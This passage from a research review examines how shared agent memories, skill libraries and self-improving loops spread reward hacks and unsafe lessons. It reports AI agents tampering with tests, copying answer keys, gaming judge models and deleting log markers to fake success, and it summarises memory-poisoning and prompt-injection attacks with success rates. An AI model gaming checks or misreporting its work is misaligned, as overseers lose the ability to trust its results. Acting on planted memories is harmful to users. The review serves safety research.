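| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the shared-memory rates are lower than the one-step rates, some of them much lower. The empty memory in the first round, when agents have nothing to copy, explains very little of the difference. If Claude Opus 4.7 had hacked at its one-step rate in the other eleven rounds, its average would still have been about 78%.

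The contents of the memory probably matter more. The one-step library held only the source's passing submissions. The memory also held the source's failures and everything the target had written, which would have been mostly honest at the start. Those entries dilute the hacks, and the target's own entries give it an example of its past conduct to continue.

The instructions also differed. In the one-step experiment, the prompt described reading earlier solutions as part of the target's routine and repeated in a heading that each had passed the grader. In the memory experiment, the target was told that it *may* consult the memory and that it was responsible for its own current task, which could plausibly lead a model to rely less on the memory. Hu and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

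Shared memory is sometimes the stronger channel. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted both hacks slightly more often through memory. Qwen3-235B also adopted Gemma's original early exit more often through memory, at 19.7% against 15.6% in one step.

A real store's rule for what it admits determines which set of rates is the better guide to it. A skill library that accepts only successful attempts, as Skill1's does, is more like the one-step library, while a log that records everything the team tried is more like the shared memory. In both experiments, the target received the chosen examples or the whole memory directly, without a search, so the effect of retrieval has to be judged from other evidence.

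### What happens after a failed test

Testing a model on a single attempt can make it look safer than it is. In another experiment, a target model that failed on its first submission saw the test output and could try again for up to eight rounds. The source's examples stayed in its context. With ten examples of the configuration file, GPT-5.5 produced a confirmed hack on 24.9% of the tasks where its first attempt had failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 19.2%. In the one-step experiment, their rates were 0.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

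These figures are only loosely comparable with the one-step rates because they have a different denominator and allow several attempts. The comparison reverses for Claude Opus 4.7, whose rate under feedback was lower, at 17.9%. A hack that works on the first attempt ends the episode, so the tasks on which this model cheated most readily are not counted.

Repeated failure without the examples probably would not have pushed GPT-5.5 into cheating to this extent. The same feedback with ten of Gemma's original submissions in the context produced a rate of only 3.9%. The combination seems to matter because the model ignores the trick while an honest solution still looks likely to work, and uses it when the tests keep failing.

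### Written plans

Hu and colleagues also had the source agents write plans in ordinary language for another model, the coder, to implement. The agents had not been trained for this role. According to a judge model, the Qwen source told the coder to cheat in 72% of its plans, nearly always openly. The Gemma source did so in 31% of its plans, and disguised the cheat as a legitimate step in about a third of those.

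The coder's job was to implement the plan, which the prompt presented as retrieved from the team's shared planning memory. The researchers measured the share of the 163 problems on which the coder produced at least one confirmed hack. They left out GPT-5.5 because filters on OpenAI's service prevented the test at scale. With the Qwen source as planner and one attempt per problem, the rate was 16.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, 13.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 5. When the coder could make up to 16 attempts and the planner revised the plan after each failure, the rate was 40.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. An untrained planner led to almost no hacks in any of these setups.

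The models rank quite differently here. Llama-3.3-70B often followed the plan, although its rate was 0% when it read ten examples of the same trick, so that 0% can't have come from an inability to write the file. Claude Opus 4.7 copied from examples far more often than it followed a plan. Perhaps a strong model finds it easier to refuse an open instruction to tamper with the tests than to question a file that its teammates seem to use routinely.

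The results with plans may be more relevant to skill libraries, because agents read skills as procedures. A model that seems unaffected by bad examples could still follow a bad skill.

### More work for the agent that cheats

An exploit can also become more common without any other agent copying it. In many systems a coordinating model, or orchestrator, decides which agent gets each task. Hu and colleagues gave an orchestrator four coders to choose from, including a source agent that cheated, and showed it each coder's earlier submissions, pass rate on the leaky tests, and labels for size and cost. For comparison, they replaced the source agent with the ordinary version of the same model under the same labels. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than the ordinary version, and they still preferred it when the researchers removed the size and cost labels.

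The orchestrators relied on a record of passes that overstated the quality of the source's work, so they could give it extra tasks without cheating or approving of cheating themselves. If the team also shares its submissions, every extra task for the source adds to the hacks that other agents will read. The propagation factor leaves this out because it tracks only what agents copy, not which agent gets the next task.

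Combining several agents' work gave some protection, but only when an honest solution had passed the tests. A model received four candidate solutions with their test results, one from a source agent and three from honest coders, and wrote the team's final version. When at least one honest candidate had passed, fewer than 1% of the final versions were confirmed hacks. When only the source agent's candidate had passed, the rate reached 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the early exit and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the configuration file.

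### Models that nobody trained to cheat

All of these experiments used Python puzzles, and the criterion covered only three hacks, all known to the researchers in advance. The main source agents had also learned to hack through deliberate training, though this limit may be less serious than it looks. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports training two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both reliably learned to cheat, and then cheated in test environments with a different structure. Evidence of spread among models as their makers released them would still be more convincing.

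*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to a replication of this kind, with 17 preregistered experiments on released models. Each programming problem had one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

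In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record was enough to raise GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%.

The agents behind the starting figure of 44% had seen no cheat, but their instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, adding that sentence alone raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Telling agents how their code is graded can apparently have some of the same effect as showing them an example of cheating.

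Vaid's rates are very high, and the design favours the exploit. No honest solution can pass, so every success is a cheat. The experiments support the claim that ordinary models copy exploits from a shared record, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens on tasks that agents can solve.

The effect also carried over poorly to new tasks when agents passed on only notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then tried another problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is the most relevant of Vaid's comparisons for agent memory, and it is encouraging, at least for notes that were not written to pass on the trick.

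Vaid's findings about which models are susceptible differ from those of Hu and colleagues. In Hu and colleagues' one-step test, Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied the hack, while GPT-5.5 hardly copied it at all. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model was susceptible, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The two studies used different model versions and different hacks. Vaid's hack, returning the answer that one test expects, is much less drastic than tampering with the test program, as in Hu and colleagues' test. Vaid's instructions also explicitly prohibited the hack. A low rate of copying in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how the same company's models would behave in another.

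Two other experiments found that a teammate's words had much weaker effects. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams, gave them tasks with a contradictory test, and told them that they had already failed three times. A scripted teammate then either posted a message or stayed silent. When the teammate admitted to cheating and said that everyone did it, 66.2% of agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it stayed silent. The effect was large in one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cheating rate was 78.3% with no message, 98.3% after the admission, and 45.0% after the teammate described an honest solution. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never opened the message.

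Timing explains part of this. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written the expected answer into its program before the teammate posted anything. An agent with a shared store usually reads it before starting work, when it has not yet chosen an approach.

The teammate's admission had a clearer effect on how agents justified cheating than on whether they cheated. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after the admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent, and several called it the team's norm. Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that cheating spread among the live agents, but only 60 of those agents posted anything.

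*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash read that another agent had altered the test file, then had to repair real software with a contradictory test. In some versions that agent had escaped any penalty, and in others someone had blocked and reversed its change. None of the three models altered the file in any of the 104 episodes. But each combination of model and condition had only two to seven episodes, and the stricter prompts stated that a peer's behaviour is not authorisation. The main measure also counted only changes to protected tests, so it would have missed a program with the expected answer written into it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated that way in every episode of Ozer and colleagues' experiment.

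A forged message saying that a person had authorised the change did have some effect in Zhang's experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol altered the tests in two of seven episodes when it had unrestricted editing tools, and Gemini did so in one of five under a looser prompt. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Vaid's view that a label such as "accepted" works partly as permission. An entry in a library of passing solutions can appear to provide both working code and approval, while a bare report that a colleague cheated provides neither.

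## How ordinary use fills a store with bad lessons

The experiments described so far started from conditions that favored exploits. Hu and colleagues trained their source agents to cheat, and Vaid chose tasks that no program could pass without cheating. In ordinary use, a bad lesson has to come from the agents' normal work.

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent that learns from its own experience changes in ways nobody intended. Some of their agents built up a memory through real work, while others received one that the researchers had written by hand. Only the first group can show that ordinary use produces bad lessons, because the hand-written memories test what an agent does with a bad lesson once it has one.

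### Harmless work, fewer refusals

The largest effect from real accumulation was seen in SE-Agent, a coding program that condenses its earlier attempts into strategies and reads them before new ones. It ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The memory was useful, raising the share of problems solved from 46% to 60%.

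Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software, once with no memory and once with the saved strategies in its context. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the memory and 87 (54.4%) with it. Successful attacks, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses in the run with memory counted as neither, because the grading scale has intermediate marks for code that is irrelevant or only partly works.

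It isn't obvious why notes on repairing software should make a model more willing to write malware. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. Perhaps a context full of completed coding jobs makes the next request look like one more coding job. But the prompt with memory was also longer than the single-line prompt without it, and it encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes. Without a comparison using irrelevant text of the same length, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the lessons themselves.

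In a second test, with a smaller model and a different memory design, the results changed in the same direction. After Qwen2.5-72B accumulated memory from short programming exercises, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

Refusing to write malware differs from refusing to cheat on a test, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, a store could make agents more willing to adopt an exploit even before it contained one. The closest evidence is weak. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool, and made sure that the tool did not work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks when it had a memory of about 1,300 plans for unrelated research questions, and in 19 without the memory. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 21 and 18. Three extra cases per model could easily be due to chance.

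### A misleading record of success

Shao and colleagues also report that in more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had succeeded before, even though these went against the interests of users or the business. The test used hand-written memories in 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the published examples, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each possible action had succeeded. Each case also included records of past successes and failures.

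In one customer service case, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy only 2%. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, sending people to the emergency room had succeeded 1% of the time, because those who turned out to be fine resented being frightened and billed. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, steady breathing and plenty of water. Claude Sonnet 4, asked a similar question, told the user to call emergency services and reasoned that the low success rate probably came from less serious cases.

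The 60% figure is an average, and the rates differed between models. In a run with separate counts for each model, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None did so without a memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged this experiment, but its verdicts differed from those of human judges in at most two cases per model.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test design to eleven newer models. The two teams share several members, so this study is better seen as an update than as an independent replication. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across all the models in each study. The figures for Shao and colleagues come from the run with separate counts.

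| Area | Shao and colleagues, with memory | Liu and colleagues, without memory | Liu and colleagues, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 90% | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 31% | 1% | 32% |

Newer models were no safer on average, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe response in any area, with or without the memory. With the memory, the other ten models were unsafe in 90–100% of the customer service cases. In sales, these ten were already unsafe in 40–80% of cases without the memory, so it explains only part of their unsafe responses there. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes in medicine and finance make a model's safety training more likely to prevail. The finance results fit this explanation much better than the medical ones.

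The records in these cases were extreme, and the prompts told the agents which score to pursue. Few real stores would record a 1% success rate for emergency referrals. But a real record could go wrong in the same way the medical one did. People who went to hospital needlessly could complain, while, as Shao and colleagues point out, people who were wrongly reassured might not be able to. If some kinds of failure never get reported, a store can be badly misleading even when every entry is accurate.

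### One rewarded refund

The hand-written cases don't show whether such a record would arise on its own. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes offline memories, which people collect beforehand and leave unchanged, from online memories, which grow while the agent is in use.

Shao and colleagues simulated an online memory for a customer service agent over 100 rounds. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customer. A model rated each reply, and the ratings and feedback went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way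 to get high ratings.

If this interpretation is right, a single rewarded mistake can be enough to change an agent's behaviour, and a test after 50 tasks may not reveal much about how the agent behaves after 60. The exact round doesn't deserve much weight, though, because with ten test questions each answer moves the rate by ten percentage points, and the logs establish only that the refund came before the change. It is also unclear exactly what the simulated customers rewarded. Only a salesperson who lies about what a drone can do gets high marks under the rating prompt published for this simulation, and that has little to do with refunds.

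Accumulated experience does not always have such effects. Liu and colleagues also monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that taking part may not have made them less safe.

### Tools outside their first task

A tool can cause harm later even if it did its first job well. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and saved it, then received a similar task in which security mattered. For example, it might write a tool to unpack an archive, then have to unpack one that could contain a file path designed to point outside the chosen folder.

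Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of the tasks, the saved tool itself was unsafe. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool before it enters the library would therefore miss nearly half of these failures.

Two of the researchers' additional examples are closer to everyday work. In one, an agent wrote a tool that found personal data in a customer table by looking for columns such as names and phone numbers. It later reused the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could together identify a patient. In the other, an agent wrote a tool that made two folders identical. When the agent was later asked to update one settings file on a live system, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted every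 other settings file in the folder. Both tools had done what the original task required, but the library didn't record the conditions that had made them safe.

These results come from real accumulation only in the sense that the agent wrote the tool during the previous task. The researchers chose the task pairs to expose known kinds of vulnerability and told the agents that creating helpful tools would be rewarded, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary tools fail.

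In the newer tests by Liu and colleagues, the unsafe rate was zero before the agents could save and reuse tools. Once they could, it ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading memory, was unsafe in 40% of cases. A model that rejects misleading advice in its memory may still run an unsafe tool, perhaps because the tool contains no advice to disagree with.

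### A lesson that was right for somebody else

When several people share a store, an agent can wrongly apply one person's reasonable preference to someone else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "unintentional cross-user contamination" in *No Attacker Needed*. Suppose one user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question but means the previous calendar year. The agent reuses the first user's definition and gives a figure for the wrong period.

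The researchers distinguish three types of contamination:

- *Semantic* contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean, as with "last year".
- *Transformation* contamination changes how it processes data, for example by rounding costs that the later user wants in full.
- *Procedural* contamination changes its method of working, for example by counting each patient once when the later user wants every visit.

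The researchers studied two systems, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It saves each question, along with background knowledge and the solution, as an example for later. The researchers ran it on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a team workspace in the chat program Slack, where the agent can see the history of its conversations with everyone.

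In one Slack example, a user wanted to post meeting notes in the general channel. The agent said that channel was for official announcements and suggested another, and the user agreed. Later, a different user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was the general channel, but the agent posted the survey elsewhere, and it reached half as many people. In another example, the agent left messages with links out of a count, reasoning that they were usually automated, and the user approved. It left them out again when someone else asked for a ranking by total messages. In both examples, the agent had introduced the rule itself, and a user's polite confirmation was enough to make it look like an established practice.

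The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times. All the later tasks had succeeded without the earlier user's entry. The table shows how often adding that entry changed the outcome.

| Type | EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | EHRAgent, eICU | MURMUR, Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
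| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| Overall | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The figure for transformations in Slack is probably low because a formatting habit seldom makes a chat message wrong, whereas a rounding rule in a database query changes the answer. EHRAgent's examples also contain code, which preserves such rules exactly. When the researchers filtered conventions out of the text before saving it, contamination nearly disappeared in Slack but remained at 33–41% for EHRAgent, because the rules survived in the saved code.

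Many of these failures would be hard to notice. On eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of them and no answer in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, the borrowed code more often broke altogether. The agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures there, which would at least let a user know that something had gone wrong.

These rates apply to tasks that a convention does not fit. They do not measure how often such tasks arise in a real organisation, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and looked for related tasks. None of the conventions was an exploit, but one user's permission to take a shortcut could spread the same way if the agent saved it without the circumstances that justified it.

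### Copying past results, errors included

Such transfers are likely because agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency "experience-following" and reports that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

They observed it in three agents with different jobs: EHRAgent again, a driving agent called AgentDriver that predicts a car's path, and an agent that classifies attacks on networked devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern.

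Such a correlation could arise simply because similar questions have similar answers. An experiment with AgentDriver gives better evidence that errors pass through the memory. Xiong and colleagues compared the normal agent with a version that retrieved the same past cases but saw the correct path in each, instead of the path the agent had predicted. The normal agent did worse from the start. When it saved everything, the gap kept growing, which suggests that errors in the memory were producing further errors. Adding noise to the paths in a fixed memory also made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks.

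The researchers then varied what the agents could save. Every agent started with 100 to 180 examples. A fixed memory kept only those examples, while the others grew by saving every result, only those that a language model approved, or only those that matched the known correct answer closely enough. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Agent | Fixed memory | Saves everything | Saves what a model approves | Saves what matches the correct answer |
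|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| AgentDriver | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attack classifier | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they kept a fixed memory, and the third did almost the same. EHRAgent's memory grew from 100 records to more than 2,400, but its accuracy fell. Saving only what a language model approved helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver still did worse than it had with a fixed memory. So the quality of the evaluator mattered more than how much experience the agent saved.

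The effect of deleting records also depended on how results were judged. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had been followed by poor results, much as Skill1 discards skills with low scores. This improved all three agents when results were checked against the correct answers. But when a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the network classifier's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, since errors in judging can cause good examples to be deleted.

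The last column of the table is too optimistic for exploits. Comparing results with a known answer leaves little room for cheating, but most real agents have no such answer to compare with. An exploit is a failure that the agent's evaluator accepts, so a rule that keeps ordinary errors out of the store can still let exploits in.

Deleting a bad record may also come too late if the agent has already drawn a new rule from its results, as in the skipped-test example. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

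### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Some developers let agents improve their own instructions in a loop. A model rewrites the prompt, the agent tries the new version on test cases, and the loop keeps whichever version scores best. Every later run reads that prompt, so it works as a small shared store. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts.

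In early runs, the agents could read files in the folder that held their skill, including results from previous evaluations that contained the expected answers. An agent that found a task unclear would list the folder's contents, open the old results, look up the current case and copy the answer. One wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." On a set of 47 contract cases, the agents scored 100%. After the old files and the file tools were removed, agents using the same skill scored 68.1%. Scores on five other sets also fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

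An error in the answer key revealed that the agents had used it. For one of the 47 cases, the key listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent could only get a perfect score by using the key.

The 31.9-percentage-point difference may slightly overstate the cheating. Removing the file tools also prevented any legitimate use of them, and in one clean baseline four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to read a file the agent could no longer open. The scores also come from single runs on one family of models. Still, the perfect scores and the recorded reasoning leave little doubt that the agents were copying answers.

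As far as Wahi reports, the agents did not learn the trick from one another. Each agent found the answers left by earlier sessions by looking through the folder, and Wahi mentions no saved lesson that told later agents to look there. A store can therefore encourage cheating without holding bad advice, as long as one session leaves something useful where the next can reach it.

The loop came close to saving this kind of advice. Three times, the model that rewrote the prompts proposed instructions telling the agent to read files or run commands, and an automatic check rejected them. Wahi doesn't link these proposals to the answer files. If one had passed and led agents to the answers, the resulting high score would have kept it in the prompt, and every later run would have inherited the method.

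Another exploit did get into the instructions. For each contract clause, a judge model compared the agent's explanation with one written by a person, and it gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The rewriting model responded by telling the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems. The loop discovered the exploit once and passed it on through the prompt, so agents could use it without intending to deceive, simply by following their instructions.

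A loop of this kind can also delete good lessons. Because of a bug, the software that prepared the answer key had marked some unlawful contracts as compliant. One of them lacked legally required tax clauses, and the agent correctly said so. The loop counted this as an error and removed the tax rules from the prompt. The new prompt made the agent worse at checking contracts, even though its answers matched the key more closely.

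In one case, the loop was improving a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The rewriting model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving usable ratings, so the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. Because most of the human ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder as the best version so far. A person noticed during a review. If the placeholder had stayed in place, the next round would have started from it.

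### Exploits in archives of programs

Some systems keep an archive of whole programs and build new ones from the best of them. Exploits appeared in such archives before language models existed. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, kept a collection of rules for making discoveries and gave each a numerical worth. The rules could create and alter other rules. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Lenat at first could not see how it had earned such a high worth.

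EURISKO discovered this exploit itself rather than copying it from an earlier rule. The exploit then stayed in the collection because the rule's false credit counted as evidence that the rule was useful. Lenat had trouble preventing such tricks while the rules could change the program's own code, and he eventually stopped them from changing a small part of it.

The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2025, used language models to write faster programs for graphics processors. It kept successful programs in an archive and used them as examples when writing new ones. After outside users found that some reported speed gains were false, Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check on their answers. The system must have found the exploit without copying it at least once, but it is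 unclear from Sakana's statement how many later programs copied it from the archive and in how many the system found it again independently. An archive that selects for measured speed would have favoured copying, since a program that skips the work can look very fast.

Inheritance is more direct in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. Its archive holds coding agents, and each new agent is an edited copy of an earlier one. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims using markers that the agent's code wrote into its log whenever it used a tool. One agent obtained a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, leaving the underlying problem unsolved. The agent had not inherited this edit, but a copy of that agent would have started without the markers and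 scored well without having to discover anything.

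## Experiments in which an attacker plants the memory

Most of the bad lessons described so far came from the agents' own work, but security researchers also plant them on purpose. Because the researchers know exactly which entry is bad and when it was added, they can follow it through a store step by step, which is much harder with a lesson that arises by accident.

Memory poisoning grew out of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the agent has no memory, the effect ends with the session, but planted content saved to memory can outlast both the session and the text that carried it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely states the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might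 leak one invoice, while an agent that saves the statement as a preference might forward every later invoice as well.

For this to work, writing, retrieval and use all have to succeed. Let $w$ be the chance that the system writes the entry. With $g$ and $a$ again standing for the chances of retrieval and use, each given that the step before succeeded, the chance that a given later task goes wrong is

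$$w \cdot g \cdot a.$$

An attack can score close to 100% on one of the three steps and still fail most of the time, so a success rate means little without knowing which steps it covers.

### The first demonstrations

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) wrote a few malicious examples directly into the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent. Each example contained a trigger, a short phrase optimised so that any request containing it would lie close to the planted examples in the embedding space and far from everything else. With fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted examples for 82% of requests with the trigger, and the whole attack succeeded for 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than one percent.

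If 0.1% of entries were poisoned, an agent that read five at random would see a poisoned one about once in 200 requests. The attack worked because the agent's search retrieved the poisoned entries, so their small number hardly mattered. But it required write access to the store and a trigger in the victim's request, and few attackers would have both.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The attacker uses a series of questions to get the agent to write a false record into its own memory, for example one that links one patient's number to another patient's data. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the record and looks up the second patient's data instead. Across three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o,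 an average of 98.2% of attempts got malicious records into the memory, and 76.8% later produced the intended faulty reasoning.

Dong and colleagues assume that all users share one memory, so one user's questions can affect another's answers. They describe this setup as common in existing agents. They also assume that whether the agent saves a record depends on the user's feedback, so an attacker using the agent can approve the record. In the accidental cases, a leaky test or a lenient judge approved it instead.

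### Planted successes

MemoryGraft is the attack most relevant to stored exploits, because its planted entries look like lessons from successful work. Its ten unsafe records made up 48% of what Srivastava and He's agent retrieved. Several were in effect reward hacks. They recommended marking a validation step as passed or changing the checks so that they always succeeded, and they were labeled as validated and safe.

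The agent was a data-analysis program running on GPT-4o. It read a documentation file and ran the code in it, which built the poisoned memory. The agent searched this memory both by keyword and by meaning and combined the top three results of each search, so it retrieved a planted record if the record ranked in the top three of either.

The 48% result is weaker evidence than it appears. The attacker's file supplied the 100 good records as well as the 10 bad ones, so the attacker also chose what the bad records competed against. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. Their figures show that $g$ is high for well-placed entries and leave $a$ unknown.

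### Three rates for one attack

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three steps for what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The user asks an assistant to read a document, and hidden text in it leads the assistant to save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The entry has no effect until the subject comes up in a later conversation.

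The researchers tested writing on 700 pairs of documents and attack goals. The goal was to change the assistant's preferences, beliefs or manner in conversation in 500 pairs, and to change what an agent did with its tools in the other 200. They tested retrieval and use separately, in new sessions where the document was absent and the planted entry was mixed in with harmless ones. The table shows the results as percentages. The writing rates are for models that manage their own memory, and the other rates are for later requests related to the planted entry.

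| Model | Conversation: written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | Actions: written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

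GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted fact about conversation, but these facts affected its answers only about half the time. Multiplying its three rates gives roughly 50%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end success of 41.0–73.9% for conversation and 3.0–66.0% for actions. When the later request was unrelated to the planted entry, success was at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions.

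Claude Sonnet 4.6 very rarely saved an entry that would change its actions, and it often explicitly refused to. Yet when such an entry was already in its context, it acted on it 60% of the time. On its own, the model would be fairly safe, since the product of its three rates is about 4%. If it instead read a store that GPT-5.5 had written, the product would be about 52%, using GPT-5.5's writing rate and Claude's other two rates. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test this combination, and Claude might treat another model's entries differently. But a model's caution when writing is clearly a poor predictor of its caution when reading, and in a shared store the least careful writer may determine what every other agent reads.

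The writing rate also depends on the software around the model. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rate for conversation fell from 99.8% to 75.0%, and Claude's fell from 64.2% to 13.6%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer planted entries when the researchers gave it the memory instructions and document layout of another company's assistant.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails to personal assistants and found a similar gap between writing a memory and using it. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour.

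The three steps also interfere with one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four existing attacks on four memory systems in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve reduced the average writing rate from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the additions crowded out the part that mattered. The search would have found the text 93.1% of the time in its original form, but found it only 77.9% of the time after the memory system had rewritten it. Estimates that combine each step's best rate from separate experiments will therefore tend to be too high.

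### Agents that use their memory more eagerly

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which content reaches an agent's long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing rule from the developer tells the agent to save whatever seems important.
- The system condenses the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends.
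- The agent turns a finished task into a skill.

In the last three channels, the model selects what is worth saving, so an attacker does not need to give it a command. Text that looks like a useful fact or a past success may be enough.

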